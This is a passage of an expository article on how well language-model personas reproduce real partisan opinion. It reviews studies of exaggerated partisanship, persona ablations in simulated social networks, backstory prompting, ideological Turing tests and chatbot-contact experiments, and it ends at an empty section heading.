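Measuring the differences between groups separately from the variety within them avoids this confusion. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) measures the differences between groups by dividing the spread of the simulated group averages by the spread of the real ones. The simulated groups are too similar if this ratio is below one and too different if it is above one. The variety within each group can be measured the same way, by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers (roughly their typical distance from the group's average) by that of the real answers.

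Suppose a survey asks equal numbers of originalists and living constitutionalists how much weight judges should give to a precedent they think is wrong, from 0 to 100. All the figures are invented:

| | Originalists' average | Living constitutionalists' average | Overall average | Standard deviation in each group | Gap ratio | Variety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
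| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 48 | 52 | 50 | 20 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model C | 20 | 80 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |

All three models get the overall average right. Model B makes the two schools nearly indistinguishable, while Model C exaggerates the difference between them and makes each one too uniform.

Model A's error is the hardest to detect because its average for each school is also correct. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of real originalists are above 50, on the living constitutionalists' side of the scale, compared with only about 2 percent of Model A's originalists. Someone relying on Model A would conclude that very few originalists respect mistaken precedents, when nearly a third do. Model A's CDP would be well above 100 percent because its two schools have so few answers in common. A researcher might respond by moving the schools' averages closer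 together, but that would make the averages wrong and leave each school as uniform as before.

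## Synthetic Democrats and Republicans

Surveys have recorded the opinions of American Democrats and Republicans for decades, so researchers can check simulated partisans against plenty of evidence. Party supporters don't share a method of argument, so the test is whether a simulation matches the spread of opinion within each party and the distance between the parties.

### What a persona prompt adds

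In an early test, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, including Democrats and Republicans. Its measure gave partial credit for close answers, so if everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" scored higher than one that answered "not at all".

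With no persona, the models' answers matched the public's on most topics about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' answers match each other on climate change. Santurkar and colleagues then told the models which group to represent, using the answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. This brought most models' answers modestly closer to the group's, but the problems found without a persona remained.

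Demographic facts alone may barely improve a model's predictions of a person's views. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models up to eight facts about real Americans, such as age, education and religion but not party, and had them predict each person's answers to 31 survey questions. The facts changed Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 37.0 to 36.6 percent and Qwen3-4B's from 39.1 to 39.8 percent. Random guessing would have scored 27.3 percent. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large election survey and found big differences between models, weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to the prompt's wording.

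When a prompt does state a person's party, a model may exaggerate how partisan that person is. Michailidis and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT answered as real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. ChatGPT's average ratings of political groups resembled the participants' ratings, but within each party its answers were more partisan. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did. The differences were 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, but averaging the two parties together hid them.

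### How a true difference becomes a stereotype

A stereotype can start from a fact. About 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide. But someone who assumes that a person of Irish descent has red hair will be wrong about nine times out of ten. People overestimate how common a trait is in a group because it is more common there than elsewhere, an error psychologists call the representativeness heuristic.

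Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, looked for the same error in models' descriptions of the two parties. They define how representative a trait is as a ratio:

representativeness = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of the comparison group with the trait

For red hair, the ratio is more than 5. A second formula, slightly rearranged here, measures exaggeration that has a "kernel of truth", meaning that it enlarges a real difference:

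predicted Republican position = R + γ × (R − D)

R and D are the average positions of real Republicans and Democrats. If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. If γ is 1, the predicted Republicans are twice as far from real Democrats as real Republicans are. A negative γ means the prediction understates the difference between the parties.

The researchers used ten ANES questions on subjects such as abortion and defense spending. Survey respondents had placed themselves on a scale for each question and had also said where they thought each party stood. Six models, all since replaced by newer ones, then placed the parties on the same scales. One question ran from 1, for a government health insurance plan, to 7, for private insurance:

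| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where party supporters placed themselves | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Where survey respondents placed the parties | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| Where GPT-3.5 placed the parties | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

γ is (6.9 − 4.9) ÷ (4.9 − 3.1), or 1.11, for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for the survey respondents. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Republicans favor private insurance more than Democrats do, but it placed Republicans almost at the end of the scale, when their real average was less than a point from the middle.

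Averaged over the ten questions, γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, compared with 0.44 for people. People's average is high mostly because of one question, on women's role in society. Real Republicans and Democrats differed on it by only about a quarter of a point, and dividing an ordinary error by such a small gap produces a large γ. Without that question, people's average falls to about 0.13, while GPT-3.5's is still about 1.5.

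Jeoung and colleagues compared two questions to test whether the models favored distinctive answers. On defense spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, the middle of the scale, but the answer that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats was 6. On ideology, rated from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common Republican answer and the most distinctive. The heuristic predicts more exaggeration on defense, where the distinctive answer is further from the most common one. Two questions are not much evidence, but all four models in this comparison fit the prediction. GPT-3.5, for example, placed Republicans 2.01 points too high on defense and 0.89 too high on ideology.

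Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from how the comparison was made. The models' answers placed "Republicans" as a party, while the real Republicans placed only themselves, and a party's leaders and platform can be more extreme than its voters. The survey respondents who placed the parties are a fairer comparison, and most models' placements were more exaggerated than theirs. The real averages also seem to combine decades of surveys, since the data run from 1948 to 2020 and include 12,902 Republican answers on health insurance. The models' answers probably reflect today's parties, which are further apart than they used to be. Repeating the test with only recent surveys would show how much exaggeration remains.

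People who learn that they are relying on the heuristic can often correct themselves, so the researchers tried three corrective prompts. One explained the heuristic before asking the question, one asked the model for its reasons, and one showed the model its first answer along with the explanation and asked for a revision. They measured the effect with another number, κ (kappa):

κ = representativeness of the most distinctive answer, according to the model ÷ share of real group members who gave that answer

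GPT-4's average κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt, compared with 18 for the real survey answers. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B started at about 11 and changed much less, and explaining the heuristic raised Llama's κ to 17.

These reductions don't show that the models placed the parties more accurately. Each model answered 20 times, and κ is very high whenever a model nearly always gives one answer for Republicans and another for Democrats, even if those answers are the true averages. A prompt that only made the answers more varied would also lower κ. Reporting the average positions before and after each corrective prompt would show whether accuracy improved.

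### Liberal and conservative morals

Moral foundations theory, a psychological framework, sorts moral concerns into five kinds: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Studies have found that liberals put more weight on the first two and conservatives on the other three. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with statements about each kind of concern, for example that a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an open model called Wizard-Vicuna. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from a study published in 2009.

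They first told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative, with no other details. They then added 14 short biographies for each side, built from traits that Pew had found more common on that side. One conservative was a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a struggling hardware store in small-town Iowa.

The table shows how far the models' average agreement, on a six-point scale, was above or below that of real people:

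| | Liberal, label only | Liberal, with biography | Conservative, label only | Conservative, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

Some plus and minus signs in the published results contradict the article's other comparisons, so the signs above are the ones those comparisons imply.

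When the models were given only a political label, their simulated liberals were fairly close to real ones, but their simulated conservatives agreed too much with all the statements. This excess agreement may reflect the models' default answers more than a view of conservatives, because the models also tended to agree when they had no persona, and telling them to answer as a conservative significantly changed their answers only on fairness.

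Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that adding biographies made the match worse. For conservatives, though, it improved the match on harm and fairness and worsened it on loyalty, authority and purity, the three concerns that set conservatives apart. The simulated liberals moved the other way on those three. As a result, the gap between the two sides on authority went from about 0.7 points too wide with labels alone to about 1.9 points too wide.

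This mostly agrees with the research on the representativeness heuristic, because the models exaggerated what distinguishes conservatives. Jeoung and colleagues also gave their models a moral foundations questionnaire and found that most overstated Republicans' concern with loyalty and authority. However, they found little distortion on purity, where the conservatives with biographies were least accurate. On harm and fairness, the simulated liberals and conservatives were too similar.

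The human answers came from volunteers and were 16 years old, so real conservatives may have changed since. The scoring is also in doubt, because the prompt gave the models a scale of 0 to 5 but the article describes scores from 1 to 6. If the researchers forgot to convert the scores, every difference in the table is off by one point. That would change which portrayals look accurate, but not how much the biographies widened the gap.

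### Removing the partisan parts of a persona

These tests show that simulated partisans are often too extreme, but not which words in the prompt cause this. To find out, Michailidis and colleagues built personas from real people's answers to the 2020 ANES, then removed the partisan statements in stages.

Each persona was a list of statements. One described a married 32-year-old data analyst from California who was "slightly liberal", thought healthcare and race relations were among the country's most important problems, and liked wine tasting. It also contained three kinds of partisan statement:

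- Love and hate lists came from ratings of parties, politicians and organizations on a scale from 0 to 100, known in surveys as a feeling thermometer. A rating of 90 or more became "You love" and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate". The data analyst loved scientists and hated Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association.
- A party label stated, for example, "You are a strong Democrat."
- A past vote stated whom the person had voted for in 2020.

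The researchers first removed the lists from the personas, then also the label, and finally the vote. Even the barest personas still included the person's ideology, main political concerns, demographics and interests.

Before the personas interacted, each one answered a questionnaire. The personas rated both parties on the thermometer, said whether each party's members were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean, and said whom they would follow on social media. The main results come from GPT-4o mini. Results from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small and GPT-5.4 mini were consistent with them.

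With the full persona, the gap between the ratings of the two parties was 15 points larger than in the real survey. The personas attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad trait to the other. All the simulated Democrats called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and all the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. The ANES has no comparable questions about traits, but real supporters of any party are unlikely to agree unanimously on this.

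Removing the love and hate lists reduced the thermometer gap to its value in the survey but did not change the trait answers. Those became less one-sided only when the researchers also removed the party label, and by then the thermometer gap was smaller than in the survey. Each kind of statement mainly affected the questions that resembled it, which suggests that the models were partly repeating their instructions, with "You hate" producing cold ratings and "You are a strong Democrat" producing loyalty to Democrats.

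### What happens when the personas interact

The researchers then put 500 personas on a simulated version of Twitter for 5,000 steps, and repeated each condition ten times. (The GPT-5.4 mini simulation was smaller because of its cost.) At each step, one simulated user saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, the user saw the post author's short public biography and follower count, and decided whether to follow them.

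They measured how divided the resulting network was with the E-I index:

E-I index = (cross-party ties − same-party ties) ÷ all ties between Democrats and Republicans, within or across parties

A score of −1 means that nobody follows anyone in the other party. For comparison, in one study of real Twitter networks, 21.5 percent of ties among US legislators crossed party lines, a score of −0.57. In another, which covered people who followed politicians during the 2012 election, 33 percent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 percent of conservatives followed liberals.

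| Removed from the persona | Thermometer gap | Traits and willingness to follow | Cross-party ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points too large | Almost completely one-sided | Almost none |
| Love and hate lists | About right | No real change | No real change |
| Lists and party label | Too small | Less one-sided | About right for Republicans |
| Lists, label and past vote | Smaller still | Less one-sided again | About right for Democrats too |

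The full personas produced two almost completely separate networks. Removing the lists and the label together caused the largest change and also weakened the tendency for the most partisan users to get the most reposts.

None of the four versions matched all the evidence. The version that got people's feelings about the parties right still produced a segregated network, and the one that came closest on cross-party ties for both parties made those feelings too mild. In the questionnaire, 46.0 percent of the barest Democratic personas and 22.4 percent of the barest Republican ones said they would follow a member of the other party. The 2012 figures were 33 and 20 percent, so the result was too high for Democrats and about right for Republicans. A researcher who checked only one of these results could easily have chosen a persona that failed the others. Michailidis and colleagues therefore recommend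 removing statements to test how much a conclusion depends on the persona, not to find the correct persona.

The real networks are imperfect standards because legislators have professional reasons for following the people they do, and people who follow politicians are probably more partisan than most. If ordinary users have more cross-party ties than either group, the full personas were even further from reality than the comparison suggests.

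The researchers also tried removing the partisan statements only from the public biographies that other users saw, which made little difference. The network divided mainly because of how each persona was described in its private instructions, and much less because of these biographies.

Researchers who use such simulations to study social media may blame the platform's feed when a simulated network splits along party lines. Here, though, the platform stayed the same, and the difference in results came from a few sentences in the personas.

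### Why a survey answer may count for too much

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, meaning how much a subject matters to someone at a given moment. Surveys ask for opinions even on questions that respondents have hardly thought about, and they mostly record what people think rather than how much they care. When a researcher turns the answers into a persona, the model receives all of them as instructions every time it acts.

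Someone who rates the other party at 5 out of 100 may still spend the evening reposting recipes and following good cooks. If a model's persona prompt includes "You hate Republicans", that sentence is still in the prompt when the model decides whether the persona would follow a cook. Telling the model that the person never talks about politics may not help, because mentioning the subject can make it more prominent.

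Likewise, a persona that states a judicial philosophy would probably apply it everywhere, unlike many of the Americans who endorse one.

The exaggerated thermometer ratings may also come partly from the personas' wording, which was stronger than the respondents' answers. A respondent who rated Trump at 10 had not said that they hated him, but the persona used the word "hate". Researchers could separate this explanation from salience by giving the model the original number instead of the word, and by adding how closely each person follows politics.

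Michailidis and colleagues tested whether other interests would reduce the partisanship. They added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political division stayed the same in every condition. As they removed the political statements, the network became somewhat more divided over soccer, but never as divided as it had been over politics.

They consider this consistent with salience, since the remaining statements would matter more as others disappear. But it also shows that the models did not treat the statements equally. If they had, loving or hating soccer should have divided the users about as sharply as party did. The models may have learned from real social media that party often influences whom people follow and soccer seldom does, or soccer may not have come up much in the news headlines that users shared.

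### Giving the persona a life story

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) added much more to each persona than one sentence about soccer, and got better results. They gave models long life stories in the form of interviews, on the theory that people understand themselves through the story they tell about their lives.

They had language models invent the interviews, using open-ended questions from an oral history project. A second model checked each answer and rejected any that contradicted earlier answers or contained nonsense, such as computer code. This produced about 40,000 backstories, which averaged 2,107 words when the interviews had ten questions. The researchers then asked each invented person about their age, education, party and so on, and used the answers to match the backstories to real survey participants.

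One test used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties' members on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is how much better a party's own supporters rate its members than the other party's supporters do:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| Five models given basic facts as questions and answers | 0.05–0.69 | 0.09–0.59 |
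| The same models given long backstories | 0.70–1.26 | 0.94–1.32 |
| GPT-4o given a backstory and simulated experts' analysis of it | 1.26 | 1.49 |

The long backstories brought all five models' answers closer to those of real people. In further tests with one of the models, longer backstories worked better than shorter ones. Checking the backstories for consistency also reduced the distance between simulated and real answers by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans.

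GPT-4o came closest to the real hostility gaps, but its answers were too uniform, which a comparison of the gaps alone would not show. Judging by the published figures, its answers varied only about half as much as real people's. Its simulated partisans rarely chose the extreme answers, such as "a lot more immoral", that some real partisans choose.

### Why the two studies disagree

Extra detail helped in one study and did nothing in the other, but the models started with opposite problems. Michailidis and colleagues built personas that were too hostile to the other party, and hoped that soccer would reduce the hostility. The models that Kang and colleagues used were not hostile enough when given only basic facts. The backstories increased their hostility, so on this test they were not a remedy for exaggerated partisanship.

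There is a little evidence that backstories can also reduce exaggeration. Another test compared partisans' ratings of the parties with the other side's guesses at those ratings. For Republicans, the difference among real people was 1.18. Qwen2.5 72B produced a difference of 4.50 when given basic facts and 1.06 when given long backstories. A few biographical sentences also removed the exaggeration, giving 0.73, so a long backstory may not have been necessary.

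The kind of model used probably explains much of the contrast. Kang and colleagues mostly used base models, which lack the tuning that turns a model into an assistant. They argue that this tuning makes a model's answers more alike. A base model may treat "Republican" as one weak clue about who is speaking, while an assistant may treat it as an instruction to act like one. The earlier research on stereotypes slightly supports this. Jeoung and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 70B exaggerated Republican positions less than the assistant version on some questions, though the two versions agreed on 40 percent of the answers.

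The added details were also very different. Liking soccer has little to do with party, and the sentence about it was not connected to anything else in the persona. A life story can explain why someone supports a party and the limits of that support. A Republican might describe a close friendship with a Democratic neighbor, which might keep the model from calling all Democrats selfish. The biographies in the moral foundations study instead consisted largely of traits chosen because they were typical of one side, so it isn't surprising that they made the conservatives more stereotypical.

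Finally, that study tested only whether backstories improved individual survey answers, not how personas decide whom to follow. In the soccer study, personas gave realistic thermometer ratings but still formed a segregated network, so more realistic survey answers don't guarantee more realistic behavior.

A fairer comparison would test base models and assistants in the simulated Twitter, giving each the long backstories and the soccer sentences. If the assistants still split into two camps while the base models did not, the tuning would be the more likely cause. If the backstories helped both kinds of model, the more likely cause would be the list format.

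Michailidis and colleagues suggest building personas from interviews, because people in an interview talk about what matters to them. This is a good reason to interview real people, but a weaker reason to use invented interviews, in which a model generates what matters to the person. The researchers avoided one source of stereotypes by not writing a backstory for "a Republican". But they still used the model to identify which party each invented person supported. If its answers relied on a stereotype, the simulated Republicans would be the people whose lives best fit that stereotype. Comparing them with interviews of real Republicans, including those who don't fit the stereotype, would show which kinds of Republicans were missing.

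## Can a model pass as a believer?

Surveys can show whether simulated Republicans hold the same opinions in the same proportions as real ones, but not whether a real Republican would take one of them for a fellow party member. The ideological Turing test was designed to answer that kind of question, though so far researchers have used it mostly on people.

### Caplan's test

Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test* reprints the June 2011 blog post in which the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test. Caplan was answering his fellow economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this and proposed joining a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who have doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really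 a liberal. Krugman would face the same test with five libertarians and a libertarian audience. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

This is close to Alan Turing's original game. As *Who are you?* (2026) recounts, Turing imagined an interrogator exchanging text messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her. In both games, the judge can ask follow-up questions and compare the impostor's answers with those of a real member of the group.

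Caplan called the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". Someone who can state a view as persuasively as its supporters and still rejects it has at least considered it. He added that the comparison has to be fair, because an economist's failure to explain an unfamiliar political philosophy proves little. Caplan's inference from passing to objectivity and wisdom doesn't carry over easily to a language model, which has not weighed and rejected a view in the way he had in mind. Passing would show only that the model can answer adherents' questions as one of them would, but that is what a user wants when asking for an originalist's argument.

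To pass the test, an impostor has to give the arguments that adherents really give, including the weak ones. This differs from steelmanning, which means building the strongest possible version of an opponent's argument. The law professor Ilya Somin, a libertarian, tried an early version of the test by writing as a liberal, and reported in The Volokh Conspiracy that more readers found his imitation unconvincing than convincing. They knew his real views, which made them wary. He also thought he had lost votes by leaving out the aggressive rhetoric that many real liberals use, such as calling defenders of free markets apologists for corporate interests.

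### Democrats and Republicans as each other

Ordinary party supporters are good at a simpler version of the test. In 2019, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and asked each to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican. The researchers assigned the party at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend. Another 746 partisans each read 16 of the statements and guessed which were real. Writers could earn a bonus by convincing most of their readers, and readers could earn one by guessing correctly.

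According to Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, the readers did about as well as chance at telling real statements from fake ones. They were no better with statements from their own party, and strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderate ones. Readers also rated the fake statements as just as partisan as the real ones, so on average the pretenders neither understated nor exaggerated the other side's partisanship.

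A statistical model trained on the text, though, could tell the real statements from the fake ones about 70 percent of the time, and a later version did better. The researchers don't identify which differences the model relied on. If the pretenders used more clichés about the other party, their portrayals were worse than the readers noticed. If they only told fewer personal stories, the model may have detected lying in general, which is little evidence of how well they understood the other side.

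When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same instructions in May 2024, it did no better than the human readers and was even more likely to accept the writers' claims.

### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used single reasons instead of whole statements and covered three British controversies: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each controversy. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people, also divided evenly between the sides, rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writers were on.

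These raters scored the reasons instead of guessing who was pretending. An imitation passed the relative standard if the imitated side rated it at least as high as that side's average rating of its own members' reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number. It passed the absolute standard if the imitated side rated it 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree").

| Writers | Side they imitated | Average rating of real reasons | Average rating of imitations | Passed, relative | Passed, absolute |
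|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Leave supporters | Remain supporters | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
| Remain supporters | Leave supporters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

By the relative standard, neither side of any controversy did better than the other. It is harder to say whether these pass rates are high. They should not be compared with 100 percent, because many real reasons would also fail by falling below their own side's average. A better comparison would be the share of real reasons that met the same standard.

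The vegans' two scores are far apart because non-vegans were lukewarm about both sides' reasons, rating real reasons against veganism at 4.49 and reasons for it at 4.55. An imitation therefore needed only a 4, "neither agree nor disagree", to pass the relative standard. Agreeing with a reason is also a poor sign of belonging to a side, because non-vegans on average agreed slightly more with the vegans' arguments than with their own side's.

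Brand and colleagues put the reasons in the first person and removed sarcasm before anyone rated them. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a plain statement of the belief. The pass rates therefore measure how well people know the other side's reasons. Unedited reasons, with the contempt left in, might have passed less often.

These results give limited support to Caplan's idea that passing is a sign of objectivity. On veganism, 70 percent of the participants who passed the absolute standard disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who failed. By the relative standard, which adjusts for the non-vegans' indifference, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. People who spent more time researching a topic, or discussing it with opponents, were no more likely to pass by the relative standard. Passing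 seems to require knowing the other side's most common reasons, which most people pick up without much study.

People don't always pass as believers. Experimental History mentions research by Mike Yeomans in which participants were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. Obamacare may have been a harder issue, or the task may have been harder because his participants listed arguments instead of writing a statement.

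### Passing while misjudging the other side

Even if Democrats can pass as Republicans, they often don't know what Republicans think. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, July 2026) reports a survey of 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about six statements, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible." Participants rated their own agreement from 1 to 5 and then estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer.

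| | Their own answers | The other party's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 1.57 too low |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 0.19 too low |

Democrats thought the typical Republican would disagree with the statements, but the average Republican agreed with them. Republicans may have flattered themselves a little, since most people like to think they are responsible. But they would have had to flatter themselves enormously for that to explain an error of more than a point and a half, and Democrats presumably flattered themselves too.

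This is consistent with the results on passing because the two tasks require different knowledge. A pretender only has to write one statement that some Republican might have written, while a survey respondent has to estimate the average view of all Republicans. Suppose 30 percent of Republicans oppose environmental regulation altogether and a Democrat believes that 90 percent do. If the Democrat pretends to be a Republican who opposes it, a Republican reader will have no reason to doubt the statement, since many Republicans do hold that view. The Democrat can therefore pass without revealing the mistaken estimate.

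The pretender can also choose the subject. Most Americans know where the parties stand on abortion and taxes, so the pretender can write about those and avoid the environment. In a survey, the researchers choose the questions. Mastroianni and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to pick questions where they expect large misperceptions, and that someone with the opposite aim could find just as many that people answer accurately. The six statements are about shopping and personal habits, so a Democrat who knew that Republican politicians oppose many environmental rules could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about Republican shoppers.

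The writers and survey respondents also have different motives. Mastroianni and colleagues paid their writers extra for being convincing. Some survey respondents use questions about the other party to express their dislike of it, which makes their beliefs about that party look more mistaken than they are.

A model could make the same combination of mistakes. It might produce a thousand Republicans who each sound real but oppose environmental rules at three times the rate of actual Republicans.

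### Ten minutes with a chatbot from the other party

After the survey, the same 500 people spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with GPT-4o, which played a supporter of the other party. The prompt included the party's name and an instruction to talk like a normal person, but no opinions. The participants then estimated the other party's answers again. Democrats' average error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 points, and Republicans' from 0.70 to 0.54. Participants also rated the other party 4.3 points more warmly on a 100-point scale.

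The chatbots achieved this even though they exaggerated the difference between the parties, which is caricature by the definition used earlier for simulated countries. When Lira Luttges and colleagues gave them the six statements, the Republican chatbot scored 3.08 and the Democratic one 4.58. That gap of 1.49 points is about three and a half times the 0.42-point gap between the real parties.

The Republican chatbot was still much closer to real Republicans than the Democrats' estimates had been, so Democrats who moved toward it became more accurate. Republicans also improved, even though the Democratic chatbot was off by 0.43 and their own average estimate of Democrats was off by only 0.19. That average was close because some Republicans had guessed too high and others too low, and their errors mostly canceled out. The typical Republican was off by 0.70, so the chatbot was more accurate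 than most of them had been.

In conversation, the Republican chatbot may have been more moderate than its score suggests. It told one Democrat that protecting the environment was important but had to be balanced against economic growth and jobs. Participants learned from remarks like this rather than from its questionnaire answers, and the two can differ, as they did for the simulated Twitter users. The accuracy test also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

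There is better evidence about whether talking to a chatbot makes people warmer toward the other party. In an experiment with 679 Democrats, those who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 out of 100, compared with 17.0 for those who had argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs and 17.1 for those who had played Space Invaders. In another experiment, 67 percent of those who had talked to a chatbot from the other party chose a three-minute conversation with a real opponent over three minutes contemplating their own death, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. In a further study of Democrats, the chatbot raised ratings of Republicans by about 10 points at first, but a week later only about one point remained, which could have been due to chance. A different statistical method found a small lasting effect.

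These later results are weaker evidence that an accurate portrayal reduces hostility. For the choice experiment and the one-week study, Lira Luttges and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2-mini and rewrote the prompt. They instructed the chatbot to be warm and self-deprecating, to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, and to admit where its own side was wrong. Many real partisans do none of this, so people may have warmed to the chatbot because it played an unusually charming Republican.

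No Republicans checked whether the Republican chatbot represented their views accurately. A chatbot that made every Republican sound like a committed environmentalist might have reduced hostility even more, and the warmth ratings would not have revealed the mistake.

### AI answers on a television debate

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) found that British adults rated a model's imitations of public figures as more authentic than what those people had really said. Their PLOS One study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, used 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC program on which panelists answer questions from a studio audience. Half of the panelists were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and writers. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, each question and the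 opening paragraph of the panelist's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person in about 200 words.

A sample of 948 people, chosen to represent the British public, rated the answers in June 2024 without knowing that a model had written any of them. Some saw one answer at a time, and others saw the real and imitated answers side by side. Both groups rated the imitations as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the real answers. The researchers measured each difference on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every difference favors the same kind of answer. For authenticity, the imitations' advantage was 0.55 when raters saw one answer at a time and 0.28 when they could compare the two. For relevance and coherence, it was about 0.8 or more in both groups.

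When the researchers attributed real answers to randomly chosen panelists, the raters found them clearly less authentic. So the raters had some idea of what suited each speaker, and the imitations fit that idea.

But the imitations had an advantage partly because the panelists were talking live on television, while the model produced finished prose. Real people also avoid questions. The researchers examined 50 pairs whose content the raters had judged to be different, and found that only the model had answered the question in 14 of them and only the panelist had in 2. A rater who expects a sensible reply may find a panelist's real evasion less authentic than the model's invented answer.

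In 13 of those 50 pairs, the model took a different position from the real speaker. Raters had judged about half of all pairs to differ in content, so Herbold and colleagues estimate that the model gave the wrong position in about 13 percent of all cases. An answer's perceived authenticity was almost unrelated to how closely its content matched the original. Raters could tell whether an answer sounded right for someone with a given party and career, but not whether that person had said anything like it.

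The raters were drawn from the general public rather than from each politician's own party, so a Conservative politician's answer might be rated by a Labour voter who knew Conservatives mainly from the news. Such a rater could give a caricature a high score. Conservative Party members might have noticed, for example, that an answer on housing left out a dispute that had divided their party for years.

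### The test nobody seems to have run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have put a language model through Caplan's ideological Turing test. In that test, members of a group would question the model and several real members, then try to pick out the impostor. Anthropic has named passing the test as a goal for its Claude models, but the published experiments all differ from Caplan's in some important way.

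*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether a model could pass as human. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, they took it for the human 73 percent of the time. The judges were not trying to find out what either participant believed. The Dennett experiment used expert judges, but they could not question Dennett or the model.

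*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) is more relevant because it had small models play political characters in debates, but it used another model to grade how faithful they were. When someone argued against the characters, they held to their ideology more firmly and produced more extreme content, whereas Coan and Surden's chatbots gave up their positions at the first objection. An hour of questioning by adherents could expose either problem, but a single written statement would not.

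Caplan's version would not be expensive. Researchers could prompt a model to pose as an originalist, put it in a chat room with five originalist law professors, and have other originalists question all six and vote on which is the impostor. If the voters were only guessing, about one in six would choose the model. A second session, with a living constitutionalist professor as the impostor, would show how well an informed human does. People pass the easier versions so often that a model's success would mean little without this comparison.

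Judges might also vote against a model because it writes like a machine, even if its originalism is flawless. Delaying its replies and having an editor put everyone's answers into the same plain style would help. The questions would also have to be new, because a model trained on thousands of originalist essays can paraphrase an argument it could not apply to an unfamiliar case. Mastroianni and colleagues threw out statements that writers had obviously copied from the internet, but this kind of paraphrasing can go undetected.

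### How a model could pass and still misrepresent the group

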